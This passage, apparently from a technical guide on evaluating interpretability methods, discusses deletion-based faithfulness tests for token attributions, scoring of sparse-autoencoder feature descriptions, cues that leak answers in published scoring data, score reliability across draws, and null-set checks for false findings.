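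The same problem affects tests of newer models. *Value zeroing* scores a token by setting part of its internal representation to zero and measuring the effect. According to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), value zeroing should in theory be the best possible method on a deletion test that measures changes in probability. The paper's own test instead counts how often the predicted label flips, which may weaken this advantage.

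### Two words that do the same job

Deletion also gives confusing results when words are redundant. Suppose a model outputs "positive" with probability 1 if a review contains "excellent" or "superb", and with probability 0 otherwise. The review is "An excellent cast and a superb script throughout the film", and each of its ten words is one token.

Leave-one-out gives both "excellent" and "superb" a score of 0, as it does with redundant planted cues, because deleting one leaves the other. Shapley values instead average the change in output from adding each word, over every order in which the words could be added to an empty text. "Excellent" comes before "superb" in half of the orders, and adding it then raises the output from 0 to 1. In the other half, adding it changes nothing. The same is true of "superb", so each gets 0.5, and the rest of the words get 0.

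With $k$ = 10%, the test deletes one word, and the AOPC is 0 for either method. With $k$ = 20%, it deletes two. Shapley values rank the right pair highest, which gives an AOPC of 1. Leave-one-out scores all ten words 0, so breaking the tie at random gives a 1 in 45 chance of deleting the right pair. A designer who deletes only one word would therefore see no difference between the two methods.

An explanation that consists only of the word "excellent" gets the worst possible comprehensiveness score and a perfect sufficiency score. Both scores are correct, because the word is enough for the prediction by itself but isn't necessary.

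Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, reduce the problem by recalculating all scores after each round of edits. Once "excellent" is removed, leave-one-out gives "superb" a score of 1. But leave-one-out gives no basis for removing either word first.

### The edited text is unlike the training data

Deleting the right tokens leaves the review as "An cast and a script throughout the film". A real model's training data contains few texts like this. The model's output may change because the evidence is gone or because the model handles broken text badly, and the AOPC doesn't distinguish between the two.

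Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how unusual edited film reviews are for Gemma-2b, a small open model. They counted a text as unusual if the model assigned it a lower probability than it assigned to 99% of the original reviews. They tested a version fine-tuned to classify these reviews and a general version trained to follow instructions. The ranges below cover three scoring methods.

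| Edit | Unusual to the fine-tuned model | Unusual to the instruction model |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the tokens | 0.3–2.3% | 20–81% |
| Replace with an "unknown word" token | 0.6–1.8% | 97–100% |
| Replace with a mask token | 0–0.5% | 93–99% |
| Keep the text but block attention to the tokens | 0–0.1% | 63–81% |
| Let a second model rewrite the tokens | 0.4–2.0% | 1–11% |

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take the figures for the fine-tuned model as a sign that it tolerates edits, but they also note that fine-tuning weakens the general knowledge of language that a model needs to detect odd text. The figures may instead mean that the model has become worse at detecting the edits.

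The wide range for deletion is a bigger problem. After deletion, 20% of the texts were unusual when tokens were chosen by gradient size, compared with 81% when they were chosen by KernelSHAP, which approximates Shapley values. A method can therefore cause a larger drop by picking tokens whose deletion leaves stranger text. Using the same edit for every method does not remove this advantage.

### Does the choice of edit change the ranking?

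Researchers have not settled on one way to edit the tokens. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) replaces question tokens with padding, and *DMDIntel* (2026) masks tokens with whitespace. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) replaces whole sentences with the end-of-text token, while *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) blocks attention to the tokens. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) warns that results depend on the edit, so comparisons should use the same one. Using the same edit makes a comparison consistent, but that edit can still favour one method.

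In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) tested three methods that use gradients to estimate how each input token affects the next-token prediction. Semantic Scope estimates the effect on one target token, Fisher Scope on the whole set of probabilities, and Temperature Scope on the model's confidence. In the main test, they replaced the top 5%, 10% and 20% of token embeddings with zeros and recorded the change in the log-probability of the correct token, so a more negative AOPC is better. The best Scope significantly outperformed the best older method in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. They also repeated the test with a different edit.

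When they used padding instead of zeros, a different method came first in one combination, a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters translating German into English.

| Method | Zeros | Padding |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −1.34 | −0.42 |
| Fisher Scope | −1.20 | −0.46 |
| Gradient × input | −1.17 | −0.43 |
| Semantic Scope | −1.06 | −0.42 |
| Temperature Scope | −0.99 | −0.48 |
| Random tokens | −0.18 | −0.14 |

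Integrated gradients fell from first place to joint last among the five methods, and Temperature Scope rose from last to first. Integrated gradients may have benefited from its similarity to the test, because this version measures how the output changes between an all-zero input and the real one. But the similarity can't have helped much in general, since integrated gradients came first in none of the other 11 combinations. The gaps with padding are also small. Liu and colleagues' main conclusion still holds after the change, because one of their methods was best or tied for best in all 12 combinations with padding.

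In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) keep the 20% of tokens that a method ranks highest and edit the rest, then repeat this with 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the method's tokens beat, so 50% is no better than chance. The comparison is useful because removing most of a text usually harms the output, whichever tokens are left.

They compared attention scores, which record how strongly the model attends to each token, with gradient scores. The ranking reversed in both of these cases:

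| Model and task | Edit to the other tokens | Attention | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, does one sentence follow from another? | Delete | 86.4% | 83.7% |
| | Insert words from other texts | 42.6% | 83.4% |
| GPT-2, film reviews | Delete | 59.8% | 52.8% |
| | Replace with "unknown word" | 12.9% | 22.0% |
| | Replace with padding | 13.4% | 21.6% |

The GPT-2 reversal means little because it comes from only 100 texts, and both methods do far worse than random tokens after the replacement. The Llama result is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show that attention is unfaithful, since words from other texts can introduce evidence for a different answer. Basu and Chakraborty filter out words that indicate a label, but acknowledge that some get through.

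Such reversals don't always happen. For attention, changing the edit moved the win rate across their 55% threshold for positive evidence in five of 28 combinations of model and dataset. Pramanik and colleagues also report that their own method, HETA, stays first and GiLOT second on deletion, insertion and retraining tests, although they omit the retraining figures.

### Retraining, and what the gaps give away

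One way to make edited texts familiar to a model is to train it on them. In ROAR (remove and retrain), the researcher removes the top-ranked tokens from the training and test texts, trains a new model, and checks how far its accuracy falls below the original model's. A large drop suggests that the removed tokens contained most of the useful information.

But the new model can learn from the pattern of removed positions. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with images that have an object on the left or the right, where the task is to say which. A good scoring method highlights the object, so the edit blanks it out. The retrained model still gets every answer correct, because the blank patch is on the same side as the object was. Because accuracy doesn't fall, the good method gets a bad score.

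They describe the effect with mutual information $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let $C$ be the correct label, $M$ the pattern of removed positions and $x'$ the edited input:

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The test should measure only the first term, the information in the values that remain. In the example, this term is 0 because only background is left. The second term is 1 bit because the patch's position determines which of two equally common labels is correct. The third term could cancel the second, but it is 0 whenever the pattern is visible in the edited input, as happens with a special filler value. The total is therefore 1 bit, which is enough for perfect accuracy.

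Rong and colleagues studied images, but their derivation does not depend on pixels. Suppose a classifier recognises formal emails by their greeting and informal ones by their sign-off. If mask tokens replace the removed words, a retrained model can learn that a mask at the start means "formal" and a mask at the end means "informal". Plain deletion hides the pattern better, but a missing greeting is still easy to detect. The leak comes mainly from retraining, because a model that is not retrained has had no chance to learn this link.

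Retraining also means testing a different model from the one the designer wants to explain. For example, a method might correctly identify "excellent" as a word the original model relies on. If "superb" appears in the same reviews, a model retrained without "excellent" can learn to use "superb" instead, and its accuracy won't fall.

### Training the model to accept masks

Madsen and colleagues avoid retraining by preparing the model for masked tokens during fine-tuning. Half of the examples in each batch stay whole, and the other half have a random share of their tokens masked, anywhere from none to all. Because the masks are placed at random, their positions carry no information about the label. RoBERTa models trained this way on 16 datasets lost no accuracy on unmasked texts, and a statistical check usually found nothing unusual in their internal response to masked ones.

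*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes such preparation in its definition of faithfulness, which requires scores to predict the effects of edits of a kind that appeared in the model's training. Basu and Chakraborty object to a related approach that fine-tunes the model only for the test, because an auditor needs to know about the model that people use. Madsen and colleagues can answer that people should use the model trained with masks, but that doesn't help someone auditing an existing model.

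The new bias favours methods that also use masks. On film reviews, the area between a method's accuracy curve and the curve for random masking was 51.6 for leave-one-out, 31.8 for integrated gradients and −3.7 for gradient × input. Madsen and colleagues argue that leave-one-out has become more faithful because the model can now handle masks. That is plausible, but leave-one-out would also do well simply because it resembles the test. The highest score, 56.4, came from a search for the masking order that does best on the test, so it isn't independent evidence. On a set of reasoning puzzles, leave-one-out had no advantage over integrated gradients, with both scoring about 40.

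### Fluent replacements from a second model

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh make the edited text more natural without changing the model. They train a second language model, the editor, to restore a text from its label and a copy with 5–50% of the tokens masked.

The test masks the 10% of tokens that a scoring method ranks highest and gives the editor the first model's second most likely label. The editor fills the gaps to suit that label. If the first model's answer doesn't change, the test masks 20%, and so on up to 50%. A scoring method does well if the answer changes after few edits.

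For the fine-tuned Gemma model, the smallest editor had to change 33.5% of the tokens on average when they were chosen by gradient size, compared with 44.6% when they were chosen at random. With integrated gradients, it had to change 45.7%, no better than chance, but the researchers used only five steps for this method, far fewer than the 100 or more in the shortcut tests. For the instruction model, the figures were 41.4% for gradient size and 44.8% for random tokens, so the choice of tokens made much less difference.

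Three different editors ranked the methods similarly for both versions of Gemma. The other edits also gave similar rankings for the fine-tuned model, but often gave different ones for the instruction model. This is good evidence that an editor gives more stable results on general-purpose models, but not that the ranking is right, because all three editors had the same kind of training and could share a bias.

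One such bias is that an editor adds evidence as well as removing it. If a method picks "is" in "The film is dull", the editor can write "The film isn't dull" and change the answer, even if the model did not use "is". The test then measures where a small edit could reverse the meaning, which may not be where the model's evidence was. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh add that an editor may exploit the first model's shortcuts.

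### Comparing translations instead

Zaman and Belinkov test scoring methods without editing the text. They give a multilingual model a sentence and its translation, match the words between the two, and check whether a scoring method ranks the matching words similarly. Both sentences are natural, so the input contains no broken text or masks.

However, scores can be consistent without being faithful. Gradient × input, reduced to one number per word by taking the vector's length, had the highest average correlation between languages, 0.72. A method that reports only how strongly a layer of the model responds to each word reached 0.70. Its result was the same whether the researchers used it to explain the model's prediction or the model's error, apparently because it doesn't depend on either. Since such a method can score almost as high as the best one, the test can't establish that scores explain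 the output. Inconsistent scores are also ambiguous, because the model may really rely on different words in the two languages.

### Choosing an edit

Basu and Chakraborty recommend using at least two kinds of edit and comparing each with the same edit on randomly chosen tokens. The edits should have different faults. Padding and mask tokens both insert a conspicuous filler, so agreement between them is weak evidence. Deletion and fluent replacement are a better pair, because deletion leaves broken text, while fluent replacement can add new evidence to the input.

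Some texts are unsuitable for this test whichever edit the designer uses. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a large language model may ignore its input and answer from memory, as in the photosynthesis example. Even without such knowledge, a BERT model that Ju and colleagues trained to answer multiple-choice questions kept its answer 64% of the time when they removed the question. The designer should report such texts separately. Finally, the designer can try each edit on a model with a planted shortcut, and reject the edit if a method that misses the shortcut scores higher than one that finds it.

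## Choosing the examples that test a feature description

Recordings of where a feature is active serve as the answer key for testing its description, so the test needs no edits or planted cues. But most features are inactive on most texts, so a small natural sample may contain few or no examples of the feature being active. The designer therefore has to choose texts on which the feature is active (positives) and texts on which it is not (negatives). The same description can score nearly full marks or no better than chance, depending on that choice.

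### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Suppose a feature is active only on the word "bank" when it means the side of a river, and a language model describes it as "the word bank". A second language model, the scorer, uses the description to predict the feature's activity, commonly in one of three ways.

In simulation, the scorer predicts a level of activity from 0 to 10 for every token. The original version averages the levels, weighting each by the probability that the scorer gives it. If "bank" gets probability 0.7 for level 0, 0.2 for level 5 and 0.1 for level 10, the prediction is 2. The designer then joins the tokens of all the texts into one series and computes the correlation between predicted and real activity.

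In detection, the scorer reads an unmarked text and judges whether any token fits the description. In fuzzing, some tokens are marked, and the scorer judges whether those tokens fit. The feature is active on the marked tokens in a positive example, while a sampling rule chooses which tokens to mark in a negative example. Researchers score both tests with balanced accuracy or with the AUROC, which is the probability that a positive example ranks above a negative one.

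In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) traces simulation to Bills and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023 for single neurons of a language model. Paulo and colleagues later added detection and fuzzing when they described millions of features. Cost is one reason to prefer detection. According to published estimates, scoring 100,000 features with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 100 texts per feature costs about $3,600 by simulation and $588 by detection.

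Huang and colleagues argued in 2023 that a description can have a high simulation score and still miss what the neuron does in the model. Oikarinen and colleagues proposed sanity checks for such evaluations in 2025. All three tests are only about when a feature is active, so they can't replace tests that steer a feature and examine the output.

### Which positives to use

The texts that activate a feature most strongly are the easiest to collect and usually show the clearest pattern. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports Paulo and colleagues' finding that descriptions based only on these texts are concise and specific but miss the weaker activity, while descriptions based on examples from the whole range can be too broad. If every positive example in a test set is also among the strongest, a description that misses the weaker activity will look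 complete.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) divide a feature's activations into four groups by strength and draw up to 50 positive test examples evenly from across the groups. They take the examples used to write the description and those used to test it from separate articles, so that the describing model can't have seen the test examples. The two sets can easily overlap by mistake. Chen found that delphi, an open-source tool for describing and scoring features, drew both sets with the same random seed, so the describing model had already read 10 of the 50 test examples for every feature.

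### How negatives decide between a word and its sense

Suppose the scorer applies every description perfectly. For the river-bank feature, the balanced accuracy then depends on the negatives as follows.

| Description | Random inactive texts | Texts with the financial "bank" | River texts without "bank" |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word "bank" | nearly 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| rivers | nearly 1.0 | nearly 1.0 | 0.5 |
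| "bank" in the sense of a riverside | nearly 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Random negatives usually can't distinguish the three descriptions. If one text in 1,000 mentions a financial bank, 95% of random samples of 50 negatives contain no such text. If every negative contains "bank" in the financial sense, the description "the word bank" gets every positive right and every negative wrong, so it scores 0.5. "Rivers" gets those same negatives right, so separating the right description from both others also requires negatives about rivers that don't contain the word "bank".

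Mixing a few hard negatives into a random sample doesn't help much. If a share $h$ of the negatives contain the financial "bank", the description "the word bank" has a balanced accuracy of about $1 - h/2$. With 10 such texts among 50 negatives, the score is 0.90, which looks good even though the description wrongly includes the financial sense. The designer should therefore report results on hard negatives separately.

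The confusing texts are obvious in this example, but nobody can write hard negatives by hand for thousands of features. Delisle and Tan find them automatically. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the model's activations by adding up one direction for each active feature, and features with similar directions often respond to similar things. Their hard negatives are texts on which the feature being tested is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active.

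They tested 100 randomly chosen features in each of eight models. One language model wrote the descriptions and another tested them, and then the two swapped roles. With random negatives, the average AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.83, depending on the model and the roles. With hard negatives, it fell in every case, to between 0.64 and 0.71. Much of the descriptions' apparent predictive power therefore came from identifying only the general kind of text.

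The choice of negatives can also change a comparison between autoencoders. Delisle and Tan compared ordinary autoencoders with ones they trained after removing the single dominant direction from the model's activations. The table shows the results for the 100 features of Qwen-2.5-7B whose removal most harmed the model's predictions.

| Roles | Negatives | Ordinary | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral describes, Qwen tests | random | 0.586 | 0.699 |
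| Mistral describes, Qwen tests | hard | 0.625 | 0.621 |
| Qwen describes, Mistral tests | random | 0.521 | 0.722 |
| Qwen describes, Mistral tests | hard | 0.509 | 0.629 |

With hard negatives, the modified autoencoder loses its lead in one pairing and keeps a smaller lead in the other. The comparison may not be quite fair, because the "similar" features presumably come from each autoencoder itself, so the two are tested on different negatives. Hard negatives of this kind can also produce low scores that the describing model could not have avoided. If an autoencoder has split one concept between two features with no clear boundary, no short description will distinguish them.

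### A filter that uses only positives

Some designers filter out bad descriptions before using them. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to describe a feature from its direction alone, so they needed reliable descriptions to train it on. They took these from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores features with descriptions and test results. They checked 200 features of a Gemma model by hand. For 155, the strongest examples had no clear pattern in common. The description was accurate for only 23 of the other 45.

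Their filter shows a language model judge up to 12 activating texts with the most active token marked. The judge identifies which texts fit the description, and rates how consistent the marked tokens are and how specific the description is. Its instructions are not to reward a description of the whole sentence or its broad topic. For instance, a digit just before closing parentheses does not count as a "closing parenthesis". Training examples had to pass two rounds. The second required scores of at least 4 out of 5 for consistency and specificity, and a match in at least seven of eight texts.

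A filter whose judge sees only texts that activate the feature should reject "rivers" as a description of the river-bank feature, because the marked word is always "bank". But "the word bank" would probably get top marks, since it fits every example, names one concrete word and contradicts nothing the judge sees. Without inactive texts, the judge can't notice that the feature ignores financial banks. This kind of filter is useful against vague descriptions, but the designer still needs inactive texts to find descriptions that are too broad.

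Filtering also removes features whose examples have no obvious pattern. These made up more than three quarters of the sample that Meng and colleagues checked. A method's score on the remaining features is weak evidence of how well it would do on the ones removed.

### Scoring well without the description

The way a program cuts and marks texts can give away the answer, even when the texts are well chosen. Chen searched four public sets of test data for rules that predict the answer without using the explanation. The clearest case is fuzzing on Neuronpedia, which has stored 1,001 runs for the 500 GPT-2 features that Chen sampled at random. Nearly all of these runs used Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer. Each item contains a 17-token window from a text, and a run typically has 20 positives and 5 negatives.

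The program cuts positives so that the feature's strongest activation falls on the ninth token, the centre of the window, as it did in 91.3% of the activating examples. It then marks every token with at least 30% of the strongest activation, which nearly always includes the centre. In negatives, it picks tokens to mark at random, but restarts the random-number generator from the same seed each time, so the marks fall in the same places. It also marks more tokens in negatives, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 in positives.

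One rule outputs "yes" if the centre token is marked. Another outputs "yes" if the number of marks differs from that in the negatives. Neither uses the description or the text. The table compares their balanced accuracy with that of the language models.

| Test data | Rule | Score of the rule | Score of the language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 | centre token marked | 0.979 | 0.838 |
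| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 | number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 | centre token marked | 0.552 | 0.794 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 | number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| delphi, default settings | 25th token not marked | 0.978 | none stored |
| delphi, default settings | number of marks | 0.944 | none stored |

The Gemma runs use longer windows, and the peak can fall anywhere in them. This removes the centre cue but not the difference in the number of marks. These results come from only 27 runs on 12 features. Current versions of delphi don't centre the windows by default either, but they always mark the 25th of the 32 tokens in a negative example. Turning centring on removes that cue but leaves another, a mark on the last token, which gives 0.994.

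The figure of 0.979 depends on marks that Chen had to reconstruct, because Neuronpedia stores the texts, activations and verdicts but not the marks. Chen worked from the program's code and had to infer which version had run. A wrong seed would change only the positions of the marks in the negatives. If those positions were random, 3.6 marks would cover the centre of a 17-token window about 21% of the time, and the centre rule's score would fall to 0.880. This is still above 0.838 on average, but the rule would score higher on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which chance could easily explain. The rule that counts marks is stronger evidence, because it doesn't use their positions and the number of marks follows from the stored activations.

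Chen also derives a limit for rules of this kind, as Proposition 3. Let $P_+$ be the distribution of some property of the marks in positives, and $P_-$ its distribution in negatives. The total variation distance $\text{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P_+$ and $P_-$ give to the same set of outcomes. For any rule $g$ that reads only this property, the balanced accuracy satisfies

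$$\text{BA}(g) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \text{TV}(P_+, P_-)\right)$$

In delphi, the 25th token is marked in every negative and in 4.3% of positives. The distance is therefore 0.957, and the best rule based on this mark scores about 0.978, as in the table. If the marks have the same distribution in both groups, the distance is 0 and every rule based on them scores 0.5.

The designer can achieve this by giving each negative the marks of a randomly chosen positive for the same feature, in a window of the same length. Chen worked out this repair but did not build it. It would leave at least one other shortcut, because marks copied onto an unrelated text will often land on words like "the", whereas most features' positives have more distinctive words marked. A scorer could do well by rejecting marks on such common words. A hard negative with the financial "bank" marked avoids this shortcut too,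 provided the designer cuts the window so that "bank" is as likely to appear at each position as it is in the positives.

### Position and order in simulation

Simulation has no marks, but centred windows still give away where the activity is. The rule here is to predict 1 for the centre token of every window and 0 for all the others. Proposition 2 gives its correlation with the real activations. Let $\pi$ be the share of tokens that are centre tokens, $\mu_c$ and $\mu_o$ the average activation on centre tokens and other tokens, and $\sigma_a$ the standard deviation of all the activations:

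$$r = \frac{(\mu_c - \mu_o)\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}}{\sigma_a}$$

If the feature is never active away from the centre, this becomes

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1-\pi}{1-\pi+\kappa^2}}$$

where $\kappa$ is the standard deviation of the centre activations divided by their average. For 17-token windows, $\pi = 1/17$, and with $\kappa = 0.5$ the correlation is 0.89. This is a realistic value of $\kappa$. If 20 windows have equally strong peaks and five are inactive, as in a Neuronpedia run, the average in units of the peak is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so $\kappa$ is exactly 0.5. On the 500 real features, the rule averaged 0.732, lower because peaks differ in strength and neighbouring tokens are often active as well.

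The order of the texts can also reveal which ones activate a neuron most. OpenAI's simulation data from 2023 combines the texts that activate a neuron most with random texts, and each file lists the five strongest texts first. Chen predicted 1 for every token in those five texts and 0 for every other token. Over 400 neurons, the average correlation was 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions. Chen thought of the rule after seeing the data, and GPT-4 never saw the order of the texts. The result therefore shows that knowing which texts are active can raise the score on these data, but not that GPT-4 used the order.

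A prediction can correlate with a feature's activations without identifying any particular token. For example, if the activations are 0, 0, 4, 0 in one text and 0, 0, 0, 0 in another, predicting 1 for every token of the first text and 0 for every token of the second gives a correlation of 0.38. In general, a prediction that is constant within each text can have a correlation of at most $\eta$, where $\eta^2$ is the share of the variance in activations that lies between texts (Proposition 1). It reaches $\eta$ if it gives each text its true average activation. In the example, 2 of the 14 units of squared variation lie between the texts, so $\eta = \sqrt{2/14} = 0.38$.

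For OpenAI's 400 neurons, $\eta$ averages 0.288, also higher than GPT-4's score. The same proposition splits any simulation score into two parts:

$$r = \eta\hat\eta \cdot r_b + \sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)} \cdot r_w$$

Here $\hat\eta$ is $\eta$ computed for the predictions. The correlation within texts, $r_w$, is computed after subtracting each text's average from its tokens' values. The correlation between the texts' real and predicted averages is $r_b$, with more weight on longer texts.

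Chen used this to compare GPT-4 with Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Jev's average score was 0.197, which was 0.037 higher than GPT-4's. About 0.027 of that difference came from the part between texts, so Jev was mainly better at telling which texts were active. Its advantage at finding the right tokens was smaller, with an $r_w$ of 0.165 compared with GPT-4's 0.143. For token-level explanations, $r_w$ is the more relevant score.

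### Cutting windows at random and shuffling descriptions

Moving the peak can fail to remove a position cue. For example, joining four of Neuronpedia's centred windows into one passage puts the peaks at the centres of the four pieces. A rule based on those centres scored 0.496, slightly more than Jev's 0.476.

For 49 features, Chen instead cut 64-token windows from ordinary web text and drew the position of the peak at random. Each feature had five windows around an activation and five random ones. Predicting the centre token scored 0.003. The best single position for all features scored 0.015, even though Chen chose it after seeing the answers. Choosing the best position separately for each feature scored 0.171, but this requires the real activations.

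The test's answer key will be wrong if the designer recomputes activations without the marker that normally opens a text. Chen first left the marker out, and the results had a median correlation of only 0.082 with Neuronpedia's values. With the marker, the correlation was 0.978. The first token of a text has unusually large activations in GPT-2, and without the marker an ordinary word takes that position.

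The other control checks whether the scorer uses the description at all. The designer repeats the test with another feature's description. On the random windows, Jev's score fell from 0.331 to 0.013, and the score of Llama 3.1 8B, using the original simulation method, fell from 0.194 to 0.019. Both models therefore use the descriptions. But Llama did no better than the rule with the best position for each feature, beating it on only 25 of the 49 features.

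Shuffled descriptions are a weak control on their own, because a random description is usually so different that a scorer can pass by recognising the general topic. Swapping in the description of a similar feature would be a harder test, just as hard negatives are harder than random ones.

Chen's experiment with a small trained scorer shows another limit. On Neuronpedia's windows, the scorer reached 0.526 with the right descriptions. It kept 31% of that score when the descriptions were shuffled and 12% when they were blank, which suggests that it depended heavily on them. But the same kind of model trained without any descriptions scored 0.438, or 83% of the full score. A model trained with descriptions may do badly on blank ones because its training included none, so training a model without descriptions is a better way to measure how high it can score from the windows alone. On the random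 windows, the score of the model trained with descriptions fell to 0.193.

### Were the features ranked wrongly?

A cue that raises every feature's score equally would still leave the best-described features at the top. Before running the test, Chen decided to count the cue as harmful if Jev's scores on the centred windows correlated more strongly with the centre rule than with Jev's scores on the random windows. The rank correlation was 0.512 with the centre rule and 0.732 with the random windows, so the test did not show that the cue had reordered the features.

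It didn't show the opposite either. When Chen ran the same test on artificial rankings, the test detected the cue every time only if the cue made up at least 70% of the score, so it could easily miss a moderate reordering.

Scores were higher on the centred windows (0.478 compared with 0.331), but the gap is hard to interpret because those windows are also shorter and include a smaller share of inactive texts.

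There is also little sign that language models followed the centre cue in fuzzing. Three scorers each accepted nine or ten of the 11 positives with an unmarked centre and rejected all five negatives with a marked centre. But 16 items are too few to rule out an effect. The scorers also did somewhat better on features where counting marks worked well, and Chen leaves open whether they used the number of marks.

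A fuzzing score of 0.84 on Neuronpedia's data isn't good evidence for a description, because a rule that doesn't use the description scores higher. The description could still be good, and the published rankings could still be right.

### How much depends on the draw

Even without any cue, another random selection of examples may give a different score. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this for about 250 features in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied the corpus from which the examples came, the random draw of activating examples, the model that wrote the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions. They also compared three sparse autoencoders for each model. Their measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

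$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variation in one feature's score when the conditions change. An ICC of 1 means each feature keeps its score, and the researchers call anything below 0.5 poor. Each cell gives the value for Pythia, then Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
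|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Describing model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

For simulation and detection, the choice of examples affects scores much more than the wording of the description. Simulation scores from one draw of examples barely predict which features will score well in the next. Fuzzing scores are unreliable both across draws and when someone only rephrases the description. Each new draw also involved writing new descriptions, so the figures don't separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the descriptions.

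The type of autoencoder mattered much less. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. The autoencoder's share was largest, at 11%, for detection on Apertus, where the corpus accounted for 50%.

Low reliability across corpora may reflect specialised features. A feature that responds to programming syntax should score differently on Wikipedia and on computer code, and van der Ben and colleagues accept that such differences may be real. But they found that scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which both contain general web text. The ten highest-scoring features on each corpus overlapped only 0.68 times as much as chance would predict. Two random lists of ten from 250 features share only 0.4 features on average, so there was essentially no agreement between the lists, which is hard to explain by specialised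 features.

These results are a bigger problem for choosing individual features than for comparing averages. If the errors of 250 features are independent, their average has an error about 16 times smaller than a single feature's. Van der Ben and colleagues found that average scores were stable under most conditions. But a change of corpus can shift all the scores together, and averaging doesn't remove that shift. The average simulation score on Pythia ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across the four corpora.

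They recommend repeating the test with several random draws before interpreting any score. If the ICC is below 0.5, or if the top features overlap less than twice as much as chance would predict, the designer shouldn't trust the ranking of single features. The designer should also redraw the negatives. A random sample of 50 may contain one financial "bank" or none, and the score of the description "the word bank" depends on whether it does.

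## Checking the test on null sets and on real outputs

Planted differences show how often a method detects a known difference. A designer also needs a null set to measure how often the method reports differences that don't exist. The methods must then also work on unedited outputs.

### Building a null set

For token patterns, the designer can randomly split the texts from one prompt into two groups without altering them, or pool the texts from two prompts and shuffle the group labels. In both cases, any difference between the groups is due to chance, so every pattern a method reports is a false finding.

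Shuffling the labels is the better check on a particular comparison because it keeps the same texts and vocabulary, and the designer can repeat it many times. If a method reports 12 patterns with the real labels and an average of 4 with shuffled ones, roughly a third of the 12 are probably false. This estimate doesn't require p-values, so it also works when the method is a language model.

The designer has to shuffle whole texts between the two groups, because shuffling single tokens would split a story's fifteen pronouns between them and make chance differences look smaller than they are. If a model has answered the same 500 questions under two prompts, the designer should swap labels only between the two answers to each question, so that both groups still cover every question.

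A few clean results on null sets are weak evidence that a method rarely produces false findings. A method that produces a false finding on one null set in seven still has about a 5% chance of passing 20 in a row. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in twenty, the designer needs 59 clean results in a row.

Some methods can't pass a null test. For example, c-tf-idf always fills its list, so it reports as many patterns on a null set as on any other data. In the Spotlight benchmarks, the language models weren't told in the prompt that there might be no systematic difference. A fair null test would allow "no difference" as an answer. A program that never reports anything passes every null set, so the designer should always give the null-set result together with recall on planted data of the same size.

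### How many false findings to expect

If a method tests 5,000 tokens at the 5% level and no token differs, it will report about 5,000 × 0.05 = 250 tokens. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 / 5,000 = 0.00001. With this threshold, the chance of one or more false findings is at most 5%.

The correction makes real differences harder to find. A two-sided p-value below 0.00001 requires a $z$ of about 4.4, instead of about 2. If 50% of the doctors are men in one group of stories and 80% are in the other, the designer needs roughly 100 stories per group to reach that threshold, compared with 20 for a single uncorrected test.

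The actual number of false findings is usually below 250, because many tokens, such as the rarest email phrases in the second Spotlight benchmark, occur in too few texts to reach the threshold. The number also varies a lot between splits, because the counts of related words are correlated. If one half happens to get more hospital stories, "patient", "nurse" and "ward" may all become false findings.

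The problem is bigger for pattern methods because 5,000 tokens form about 12.5 million pairs. Most of these pairs rarely or never occur, but correcting for all of them would require a p-value below 0.000000004. The designer can get a more suitable threshold by shuffling the labels 1,000 times, recording the smallest p-value among all candidates each time, and setting the threshold so that only 50 of the 1,000 fall below it. Like the correction, this limits the chance of any false finding to about 5%, but it also accounts for tokens that occur together and candidates too rare to matter.

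### Token scores when there is nothing to explain

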